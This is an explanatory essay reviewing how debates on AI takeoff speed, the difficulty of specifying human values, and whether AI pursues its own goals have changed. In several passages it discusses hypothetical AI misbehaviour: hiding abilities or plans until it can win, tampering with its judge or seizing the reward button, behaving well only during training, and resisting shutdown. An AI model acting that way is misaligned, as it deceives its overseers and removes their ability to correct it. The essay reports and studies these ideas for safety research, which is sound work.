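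If an economy doubles in *n* years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/n) − 1. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Ten years of 19% growth would make the world economy more than five times as big, while ten years at the present rate would make it about a third bigger. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling, at about 9% a year, before the first two-year doubling, at about 41%.

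A "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. Some readers complained that Christiano's name for his view was misleading, because they had associated the phrase with human-level robots walking around for decades. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about what the world would look like just before superintelligence. He thought weaker AI would already have transformed it, so AI would have large effects sooner than it would in a sudden takeoff.

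Christiano mainly argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something a little earlier. If an AI could transform the economy in a year, a somewhat weaker one would already have been very valuable, and someone would have built it first. He had to explain why human abilities did not seem to develop this gradually, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but never developed advanced technology. He answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so a small change could improve that skill enormously. AI companies work directly on making their products useful, so they would not leave such an easy improvement unused for long. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

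Yudkowsky thought the example of chimpanzees proved more than that. By adding fairly few genes, evolution had turned something like a chimpanzee into a creature that could do nuclear physics, although none of its ancestors had needed to. He argued that there must therefore be designs whose abilities suddenly widen, and that AI researchers might find one. Alexander ended up thinking that people should not put much weight on the comparison.

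Christiano's essay changed minds before GPT-3 existed. Several readers said it had moved them towards expecting a gradual takeoff, and some mentioned its argument about chimpanzees. At least one moved the other way because he already knew Christiano's view and had expected a better case for it. There was little new evidence at the time, so people were responding to the argument. Christiano was well known in the community, but the readers' comments show that they had thought about what he wrote.

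Kokotajlo accepted the question of how fast AI would improve but objected to using economic growth as the measure. He argued that AI could put the future beyond human control well before its effects appeared in the growth figures.

### The 2021 exchanges

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in an online chat, and the two then argued for several days. Yudkowsky said his "mainline view" was that growth would stay at 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from having much economic effect, and could imagine AI destroying the world before governments approved self-driving cars. He also thought a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it could win.

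They disagreed most directly about self-improvement. Christiano proposed asking how long any given AI system would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. He guessed that this time would fall smoothly, perhaps halving every year. At that rate, an AI that needed two hours would come about 13 years after one that needed two years, and the slower AI would already have reached superintelligence by then.

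Yudkowsky instead expected a threshold, like the one in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows without limit. Similarly, he thought an AI just short of the threshold would never take off, while a slightly better one might take off very quickly.

They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Yudkowsky saw it as a sudden jump. Christiano compared it with the records of earlier programs and at first put its successor, AlphaZero, about five years ahead of the trend. After rechecking the numbers, he raised this to ten years, which he admitted was a lot more. But very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it, and he expected jumps to be rarer in fields where companies were already spending billions.

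These differences should have produced plenty of bets, and Christiano kept asking for some. He complained that Yudkowsky said events had surprised other people but didn't say in advance what he expected. For example, Christiano predicted that AI coding assistants would start out nearly useless and improve steadily, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or if they leapt ahead in two. He did name some events that sounded more like Christiano's future than his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but bets on most of them could not be settled until very late.

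Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on only one bet, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if an AI won, enough to double the odds that his view was the better one, but Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if none did, because both had thought a win unlikely.

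Yudkowsky won. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reported that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level under the same time limits as the students and without tools. Christiano confirmed that the related prediction market should pay out. But the model solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, and Christiano was right in a separate forecast that gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in that period.

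Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, roughly doubling the odds. The increase would be somewhat smaller if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He also thought the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. That reservation is weaker now, because the model came out of the most crowded part of AI research, and OpenAI said its success had not come from a narrow method made for the contest.

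### What happened between weak and superhuman

Yudkowsky had already admitted part of his error in 2021. He told Ngo that he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his best answer to Hanson, and had missed the more boring possibility that AI would get a long way just by getting bigger. He didn't think his argument about self-improvement was false, only that other things had happened first. He said that GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei and Christiano.

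Yudkowsky went further in the spring of 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the steady progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had made him expect a more gradual takeoff. He said he had come to expect this "a bit more", and that GPT-4 had stayed in "a weird, near-human space" for longer than he had been picturing. He thought he had made the predictable mistake of spending too little time thinking about AIs with some abilities and not others, because an AI with every ability is easier to imagine.

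But when Patel asked how his picture of intelligence had changed, he answered, "Very little." He still expected FOOM once AIs could build other AIs better than people can. When asked how long AIs would stay near human level before then, he shrugged. The evidence had changed his account of the years before FOOM, but he had a reason to keep the rest of his view, because GPT-4 could not yet build AIs better than people can.

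Progress since then has mostly matched what Christiano expected. AI's ability to write software improved in many steps, from finishing a line of code to doing jobs that take a person more than a day. The automation of AI research has also been gradual so far. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI doing all AI research sounded like something that would happen "after the end of the world". AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, while people still direct the work.

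Investment has also followed Christiano's forecast. He imagined Google alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and the wider industry spending trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Christiano's scenario hasn't fully happened yet, but according to *What just happened?*, the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production.

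Some of Christiano's predictions were wrong. He predicted that Nvidia would lose its large profit margin on AI chips as competitors caught up, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost the same bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world. He was also too cautious about coding assistants. Five annual doublings from $10 million would have brought their annual revenue to $320 million, but by 2026 they were earning billions. Progress was smooth but faster than he had expected.

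In *What just happened?*, Ngo concludes that Christiano "has been vindicated" in expecting a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally did. This is partly fair. Commercial chatbots have improved for four years, and the several companies making them keep catching up with one another, which would not have happened if a project had started in a basement and overtaken the world within weeks. But Christiano's own definition of slow takeoff remains untested, because world output is still growing at about 3% a year and the four-year doubling it requires hasn't begun. Growth so far is also consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction that it would stay ordinary until the very end.

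### The new case for a fast takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, doesn't think language models are much evidence about the speed of takeoff. His 2025 essay "Foom & Doom" defended something close to the old picture. He expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet and that learns more like a human brain. People can found companies and invent new sciences with a brain that uses very little power and learns from far less data than a language model needs. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning method can do the same without an enormous data centre. He thinks a small group could then go from an unimpressive-looking system to superintelligence before the rest of the world noticed, even if the AI didn't improve itself.

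If Byrnes is right, the smooth progress of language models is irrelevant here, because it is progress on a different kind of AI. He has a real reason to think so, since brains do learn efficiently. But it is hard to see what language models could do that would count against his view, short of becoming superintelligent. Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky also applies to Byrnes's argument. Companies are now looking very hard for more efficient learning methods, and they would have good reason to sell an early, mediocre version of the one Byrnes has in mind.

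More people now expect a fast takeoff that begins with language models. Tom Davidson, who adapted Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, is one of the researchers most associated with this idea, and Greenblatt also takes it seriously. They describe a "software-only singularity", in which AIs do the work of AI researchers and improve the software so quickly that progress becomes extremely fast before anyone has built many more chips.

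Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. If it takes 1.5 times as much work, twice as many researchers will finish it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9, then about 7, then about 5, and the infinite series would add up to four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

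The supply of chips limits this process, because researchers have to test their ideas and large tests need chips. A million artificial researchers sharing the same data centre might spend most of their time waiting to run tests. Software also can't become more efficient forever, so the series would stop at some point. The explosion could still be large despite these limits.

This argument has the same loop of self-improvement as FOOM, and a threshold much like the one in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. But here the threshold separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, and progress just past it would speed up only gradually. Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that software would matter more and more compared with hardware as AI approached human level, which the newer argument requires.

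The new version differs greatly from Yudkowsky's, though. His AI needed a few insights and an ordinary computer. The new version needs some of the largest data centres ever built, which only a handful of companies can afford, and it starts after years of visible progress. It also allows for months or years of acceleration, where Yudkowsky had spoken of weeks or hours. It closely resembles a scenario that Christiano described to Yudkowsky in 2021, in which AI would double in ability every year until it took over its own development. The next doubling would then take six months, the one after that three, and so on, so that all the remaining doublings would fit within a year. Christiano called this the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, and said it was rather unlikely. Ngo reports that Christiano has since taken the idea of an imminent software-only singularity seriously in unpublished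 talks and writing.

So most of these people have not gone back to the 2008 prediction. They think the gradualists were right about how AI would reach roughly human level and may be wrong about what comes next. AI could improve along a smooth curve and still fail Christiano's test. If software improved explosively for a year while new factories were still under construction, output might not double over four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky told Christiano that a slower takeoff would not save anyone.

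Ngo does not expect a software-only singularity, but he thinks the people who do have an awkward history to explain. Some safety researchers used to defend work that sped up AI by appealing to an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that people could make all at once later. They argued that using up those improvements early would make later progress slower and safer. Christiano made an argument of this kind about training AI on human ratings. But later progress would slow only if something ran short, and researchers usually expected that to be chips. If software alone can produce an explosion, a shortage of chips may not slow it much, and the earlier work may only have brought it closer. Ngo concludes that this defence is no longer coherent. A defender could still say that hardware limits how far the explosion goes, or that the early models taught researchers things they needed to know,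 though the second is a different justification from the one they gave at the time.

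## Did views change on how hard human values are to specify?

The people who build a powerful AI have to give it the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares used to spend a lot of effort explaining how hard it would be even to state those goals. Then GPT-4 answered ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had been discussing alignment on the forum LessWrong since 2019, argued that MIRI should admit this part of the problem was easier than it had thought. Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that he had misunderstood their earlier views.

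### The wish and the broom

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. This person owns an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until the requested outcome occurs. The owner sets the chance of a reset after each possible outcome. If that chance is 99% after a fair coin lands heads and 1% after it lands tails, the coin will end up tails 99% of the time.

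The Pump doesn't take requests in English, so the owner scans in a photo of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which makes a reset unlikely.

Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. The owner also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and the lives of any rescuers, and would have to weigh all of these against each other. A human rescuer would never consider most of the terrible plans, so the owner doesn't think to rule them out. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This idea, called the complexity of value, is that even the shortest complete description of what people want would be long, and that a simple goal such as happiness can't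 replace it.

In a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Suppose the broom's program scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and picks the action with the highest expected score. If the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.999. If one more bucket would make it 99.91% sure, it fetches the bucket, because that raises the expected score to 0.9991 and the wet floor doesn't affect the score. It would also have a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for fictional AI.

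### What Barnett argued

The argument that followed was confusing because it involved three different problems. The first is getting an AI to understand human values, meaning that it has accurate beliefs about what people want. The second is specifying those values in an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and reliably rates how good it is. The third is getting an AI to care about human values, so that it acts on them. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes without caring about them, and an honest adviser can tell people what is right whenever they ask without making them follow the advice.

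Barnett's argument went like this:

1. MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values.
2. MIRI did say that it would be hard to get an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and it treated this as an important part of alignment.
3. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. People can ask it whether an outcome is good, and it usually gives a reasonable answer.
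4. MIRI should therefore think that at least this part of alignment is easier than it used to believe.

He did not claim that alignment as a whole is easy or that GPT-4 cares about human values. He thought that getting an AI to care about them remained an unsolved problem, and that people would still need ways to supervise AIs more capable than themselves.

Bensinger couldn't see much difference between an AI that understands values and a function that reports them. Barnett answered that an AI might understand human values and then lie about them or say nothing, whereas people can use a function whenever they like. The difference is real, but Barnett exaggerated it by calling GPT-4 "transparent", since people can read its answers but not the calculation that produced them.

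### The burning building with a language model

Suppose the owner of the Outcome Pump also has a good language model, and asks it to rate several ways of getting the mother out. The model will rate a firefighter leading her down a safe staircase above an explosion that throws her body clear. It can also rate cases nobody listed in advance, such as whether it would be acceptable for the dog to die while fetching help. The owner no longer has to write patches. This is substantial progress on the problem in the essay, where the owner had no way to tell the Pump which outcomes were bad.

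Suppose the owner connects the model to the Pump, so that time resets unless the model gives a high rating. The model needs some way to find out what happened, such as a camera or a written report. The Pump will then produce whatever gets a high rating, which could be a real rescue, a convincing false report, or a strange piece of text that happens to make the model give top marks. The essay already contains a version of this problem. The Pump has a regret button and avoids futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam crushes the owner before they can reach it.

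A language model that carried out the rescue itself would avoid some of this trouble, because it wouldn't search every possible future for the one with the highest rating. People use AI agents in roughly this way. Barnett predicted in 2023 that AI systems of the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, and so far he seems to be right. People now give agents whole software jobs, which would hardly be practical if they had to write out every preference. But a model that can identify the best rescue might still not carry it out when nobody is checking, and whether models have goals of their own is a separate question.

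### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said he had always distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and that MIRI was talking about preferences. He argued that the complexity of value mattered because an AI was unlikely to end up with such a complicated goal by accident. There are 2^*N* possible descriptions that are *N* bits long, so even 20 bits allow about a million, and human values would take far more than 20 bits to describe.

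Barnett accepted another commenter's summary of his answer to this. According to the summary, a programmer no longer has to put all those bits into the AI's goal, because a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what's good is enough.

Bensinger asked what anyone gained by this, since an AI could already ask a person. In the same discussion, the approach was compared to phoning a friend. "Dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short instruction, but nobody thinks it solves part of alignment.

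Some readers thought this was a bad analogy. A person on the phone is slower and less intelligent than the superintelligence making the call, and can't take in everything relevant to its decision. Developers could instead build a language model into the AI, where it would share the AI's knowledge and help with every decision. A model can also judge far more examples during training than people can. These are good reasons to prefer a model to a person on the phone, but they don't show that an AI trained on the model's judgements would come to care about what is good rather than about getting high ratings.

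MIRI's side had an explanation for why it should be harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it understand them. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and does worse at its tasks, but an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics as one that does. So general training should improve an AI's beliefs without improving its values.

The blogger 1a3orn, who had scored Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, replied that developers decide what training rewards, so if half the examples reward an AI for behaving well, training will penalise bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. MIRI's side replied with the example of an AI whose developers want it to produce as much diamond as possible. If the AI wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that producing diamond is the best way to get what it wants, it will behave just as well in training as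 an AI that wants diamonds. 1a3orn is right that developers can penalise bad behaviour, but doing so doesn't distinguish between two AIs that behave well for different reasons.

Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, raised a related problem with Barnett's plan. Barnett wanted to use a language model as the judge and assume that researchers would separately find a way to make another AI pursue what the judge approves of. Kokotajlo asked whether the second AI would pursue high ratings from the judge, outcomes the judge would rate highly if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that are actually good for people. An AI that pursued high ratings would tamper with the judge if it could. Kokotajlo thought that getting an AI to keep the intended goal in unfamiliar situations was "basically the whole alignment problem".

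In a later exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky made a similar point about the physical world. He argued that nobody can connect a mathematical function directly to an AI's desires. Something physical, such as a person pressing a button, has to deliver the ratings, and the AI might learn that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. He allowed that a perfect judge of outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but thought they would still be too hard. Barnett was more hopeful that people could stay in control of the judge, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing it.

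Soares didn't think GPT-4 had specified human values at all. When a model recommends calling an ambulance because a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, he argued, it is only answering an ordinary question. The hard part, he said, is choosing a goal that will still be good when something much more capable than a person pursues it as hard as it can. He didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either.

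Barnett thought this standard was too high, and that MIRI had not held to it consistently. Mickey's broom, for example, didn't need superhuman moral judgement. Yudkowsky had written that he was only asking for an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone, not one with perfect values. He had also said he would rather enhance human intelligence than build AI from scratch, even though the enhanced people would start with ordinary human morals. Bensinger partly agreed. He thought an AI that lets people correct it would need far less information about human values than one that behaves like a trustworthy person. He would have been satisfied with an AI that did one useful job and then shut itself down, but he objected that nobody knew how to give an AI even that simpler goal.

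When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to produce anything like Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want on reflection. But he admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability they were arguing about.

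### What the old texts support

The older texts clearly support MIRI's claim that it expected AI to understand people. In its research agenda, first issued in 2014, MIRI warned that a system smart enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily follow them. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. It understands its programmers well enough to know that they would object to its plans, so it hides those plans to keep the programmers from changing its goal.

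But the texts mostly support Barnett on specification. The version of the same agenda published in 2017 called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. An explainer on the website Arbital, which Barnett believed Yudkowsky had written, said that a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value would probably solve "the whole problem". It added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had quickly failed.

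MIRI can answer that "true value" means much more than an ordinary person's opinion. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the future would contain borderline cases that people could settle only through new moral arguments, so no set of labelled examples could fully teach an AI what "good" means. One commenter suggested that Barnett meant the values people report when asked, while MIRI meant the values they would reach after long reflection. GPT-4 is much better evidence about the values people report. But Arbital also discussed a less ambitious AI, which would need to know only enough to do a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. It called building even this AI "insanely difficult", and listed describing the task safely as one of the difficulties.

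Soares's talk supports both sides. He imagined a box that could find the input that maximizes any mathematical function, and said he would know how to cause a catastrophe with it but not how to do any good. The box does exactly what its user asks, so he must have lacked a good specification. But he also said the most important part of alignment was being able to "crack open the hood" and check whether the AI's goals matched the ones its makers had trained it for. He compared training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who want love, beauty and good food.

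Another disputed sentence comes from a paper by Soares about how AI could learn values, which warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett read this as a prediction and thought GPT-4 had undermined it. Bensinger said the sentence was about finding the part of an AI that represents what people want and connecting it to the AI's own goals. The paper partly supports Bensinger's reading. It describes an AI that wants diamonds and looks for carbon atoms in its model of the world. If the AI then improves its predictions by modeling the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything that counts as carbon, and its goal would stop working.

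In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He is right that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that the essay doesn't predict what AIs will fail to understand. But people had long used the story to explain AI, so it was reasonable for readers to take it as a warning about AI. *Value is complex and fragile*, an introduction from 2012, said that it was more accurate to imagine advanced AI as an Outcome Pump than as a super-butler, and that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do". Rational Animations' 2023 video *The hidden complexity of wishes* adapted the story to explain why it is so hard to give AI human values.

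The Pump also does whatever its owner specifies, so the story can't illustrate an AI that can identify the right goal but pursues another. The owner fails only at specifying the goal, which Barnett said MIRI had considered hard.

MIRI also didn't expect people to write out all their values by hand. Soares said in 2017 that AI systems would have to learn them. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, Bostrom called writing a list of everything we care about "a task beyond hopeless" and proposed building an AI that would learn what we value and be motivated to pursue it. So an AI learning about values from data was expected, but it was surprising that a model trained mainly to predict text learned so much about them, and did so long before superintelligence.

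GPT-4 doesn't show that human values are simple because, as Bensinger pointed out, it can learn many complicated things. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times the size of the human genome, which Yudkowsky had treated as the source of human values. The 2007 claim that human values are complex therefore still stands, but getting a usable description of them has become much easier in practice.

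Barnett is right that MIRI should have become more optimistic about specification. How much that should change its view of alignment depends on how much of the problem specification was. Soares put choosing what to aim for at less than 20% of the problem, so even a complete solution to that part would leave most of alignment unsolved. This is a reasonable defence, but MIRI's best-known examples didn't make those proportions clear. Soares said he had often started with the fragility of values because it was the easiest step for a new audience to follow.

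Bensinger conceded more, saying that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had been needlessly confusing and that MIRI should have been clearer about how important it was to get a goal into the AI at all. He also thought his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" had been wrong to suggest that programmers could give an AI a utility function they had written by hand.

### When AI was supposed to understand English

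A commenter called gallabytes made a different criticism, about timing. Everyone agreed that Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to understand people. But gallabytes said Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts very slightly before it became superintelligent at the earliest, which would be too late for people to use that understanding to make it safe.

Barnett found some support for this in a 2010 comment that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", which Yudkowsky called well said. The comment was about how quickly AI would become powerful after learning English, not about alignment, but it still suggests that Yudkowsky expected a short gap between the two. Bensinger confirmed that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science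 in general. He said this had changed some of their models of AI, but denied that they had ever thought better language ability would solve a major part of alignment.

Yudkowsky replied to gallabytes that the success of deep learning was "a huge update against alignment success", because deep learning is so opaque. He considered language models a small update in favour, because people might find a way to make human sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. MIRI had taken an early interest in this through its Visible Thoughts Project. He saw little hope in a model's ability to answer moral questions, because he wouldn't want to put its predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give an AI goals such as having little impact on the world and letting people correct it, and he said these weren't in the training data because people don't have those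 values.

Another commenter answered that people do talk about these goals, so a model can learn what they are. That seems right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument about the training data, but not his point that knowing about a goal is different from having it. Another dispute was over whether neural networks are opaque. The commenter Noosphere89 called them "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every number inside them. But researchers can do that and still not know why a network gave a particular answer.

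Yudkowsky's pessimistic update reflects a concern he had well before GPT-4, since he complained in 2006 that neural networks were too opaque to be safe. His optimistic update looks too small. In 2023 gallabytes suggested making AI systems think in written text that people could read, and the reasoning models that arrived the following year write out their steps. If those steps reflect what the model is really doing, researchers can read them to look for bad intentions, an option they wouldn't have had with most of the machines MIRI used to imagine.

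### Researchers outside MIRI

Barnett later extended his criticism to other alignment researchers. In 2019 Rohin Shah had co-written a blog post about household robots that might break a vase while cleaning because nobody had told them not to. Barnett imagined someone building a robot that cleans well, breaks nothing and lets people switch it off. He expected many people on LessWrong to respond that they had never considered this the hard part, but thought it would be difficult to find any of them saying so at the time.

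At least one person, MIRI's Abram Demski, had said something close to it. In a 2018 discussion of vases, he warned that methods for keeping current robots from breaking things might fail badly for very intelligent systems, and that a large literature on such methods could make matters worse. Barnett thought this was only weak evidence, because a good solution for household robots might also work for more capable ones.

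Shah had changed his mind before GPT-3 existed. When he started in AI safety in late 2017, he thought the problem was to write a utility function for an AI to optimise, and that the fragility of human values was a main difficulty. He now calls this "clearly wrong". By mid-2019 he was probably less worried about fragile values, because he expected neural networks to learn many of the same concepts as people. He had also been reconsidering deep learning since June 2018, when OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 did far better than he expected with very simple methods. But he admitted that he kept working on some projects based on his old view, partly because he liked to finish things and partly because he needed a doctoral thesis.

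Christiano had less to revise because he had repeatedly written that AI would be good at predicting what people would approve of long before it became catastrophically dangerous. He worried instead about AIs whose plans were too complicated for people to evaluate, and about AIs that behaved well only until they could take over. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky had not really acknowledged how different 2023 looked from what Yudkowsky's writing would have led people to expect.

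Christiano admitted one large mistake about training. Around 2018, he expected most of the computation to go into reinforcement learning on long tasks, which he feared would make models much more capable and harder to align. Early chatbots needed much less reinforcement learning, so he became more optimistic about alignment, though he warned that it might become important later. Reinforcement learning has since become important, which weakens part of his reason for optimism.

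## Did views change on whether AI would pursue its own goals?

A model can identify the best way to rescue someone from a fire without having the goal of rescuing anyone, or any goals at all. Early writers on AI risk expected a capable AI to have goals and to keep pursuing them when people got in the way. Most of the danger they described depends on this, because an AI without goals has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

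### The argument from coherence

Their best-known argument was about consistency. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers. A trader can give it a cherry for its apple, a banana for the cherry and an apple for the banana. The AI then has an apple again and has lost three cents.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few rules, including one that forbids circular preferences, will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Yudkowsky argued that a very intelligent AI would look like this to people, because it would already have corrected any inconsistency they could notice. Many readers further assumed that such a maximiser must be pursuing some outcome in the world, and would therefore want resources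 and resist interference.

Rohin Shah attacked that further step in 2018. Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. Anyone can write down a utility function that gives it a point for each twitch it was going to make anyway:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far. The robot maximises this function perfectly, and no trader can cheat it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. You can write such a function for any behaviour, so you can't infer whether an AI has goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function. Shah agreed that people might well build AIs with goals, since those would be useful, but that is a prediction about people that no theorem establishes.

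Most of Shah's critics accepted the mathematics. One reviewer objected that Yudkowsky had made only the weaker claim that an agent with goals should maximise expected utility. Shah answered that readers took away the stronger claim whatever Yudkowsky had meant, and that he himself would have benefited from the correction two years earlier.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that consistency doesn't guarantee goals but pushes towards them, because if an AI has even rough goals, its inconsistent habits will get in the way of them. *There are no coherence theorems* criticises the original argument more strongly, denying that any theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losing out by its own standards. For example, an AI might have no settled preference between two options and still avoid every bad trade, as long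 as it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

A later defender of Yudkowsky's argument appealed to reinforcement learning, arguing that if developers grade an AI on its results, training will remove circular habits and any preference for twitching. This is a much better argument because it supplies what Shah had said was missing, a reason to expect the AI to care about outcomes. Shah had already moved in this direction. About a year after his original post, he wrote that deep reinforcement learning now seemed more likely to produce general AI, which made him expect powerful systems to be more goal-directed.

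### Goals that nobody wrote

"Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, explained how a neural network could acquire a goal that nobody had given it. Training searches for network settings that score well. One way to score well on many tasks is to be an optimiser, a system that considers possible actions and picks whichever best serves some objective. Training might therefore produce an optimiser, and its objective might differ from the one its developers used for scoring.

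If every maze in training has a green sign at the exit, a network that looks for exits and one that looks for green signs will get identical scores. The developers will discover the difference only when somebody moves a sign. Hubinger and his colleagues worried most about a learned optimiser that understands it is in training. It would have a reason to behave as its developers want until they could no longer change its objective.

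Collier complains that once neural networks had become the dominant approach, Yudkowsky and Soares stopped arguing that programmers would specify the wrong goal and argued instead that training would produce one. Her complaint is weakened by the fact that researchers close to MIRI had published a detailed argument about training producing the wrong goal a year before GPT-3.

Early tests gave the theory little support. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, and his colleagues studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They found that it had several redundant representations of the cheese's location, whereas Turner thought the theory predicted something more unified. But a maze-solving network is weak evidence about large models that do many tasks.

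### A producer of characters

GPT-3 didn't fit any of the three kinds of AI that early writers had imagined. Scott Alexander described them in *Janus Simulators* (2023). An "agent" would set about stopping global warming without further instructions. A "genie" would write an angry letter to the coal industry when told to, then wait for its next order. An "oracle" would explain how best to stop global warming and leave people to act on the explanation. Writers spent much of the 2010s arguing over which design was safest.

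GPT-3 continued whatever text people gave it. The *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* says the alignment community nevertheless tended to treat the model as a kind of agent, or even as a maximiser of expected utility.

In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus instead argued that it is a mistake to ask what GPT wants, though one can ask what a character it produces wants. Janus called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compared GPT to the laws of physics, which govern a scheming politician without having the politician's ambitions. Similarly, a model that continues a detective story has to produce both the detective and the murderer, without adopting the goals of either. On this view, ChatGPT is a simulator that further training has taught to play one character, a helpful assistant, nearly all the time.

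The view of models as simulators corrected a real confusion, and it came from people who had spent a long time using the models. Some readers thought it added little to the statement that the model predicts the next word. It is less reassuring than it first appears, because a simulator can produce a dangerous character, and a developer who trains it hard enough on results may end up with a single character that has goals of its own.

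### What reward does

Turner's change of mind is unusual because he turned against his own theorems. He had proved that, for most reward functions, the best policy is to keep options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads to one final state, such as being off, and a door that lets it choose among three others. If the rewards of the four states are random and independent, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the second door is the better choice three times out of four. The theorems generalised this to much larger problems, and people cited them as mathematical support for the idea that AI will seek power.

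Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) argued that the AI safety community had misunderstood reinforcement learning by treating reward as something a network learns to want. The training program uses reward to strengthen whatever calculations led to the rewarded action, so a network could go through all of its training without ever representing reward, let alone wanting it. Similarly, a person can know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, and Turner no longer thought that trained networks resembled such policies. He later said that he fantasised about retracting the best-known paper, although he stood by a follow-up that didn't assume optimal policies.

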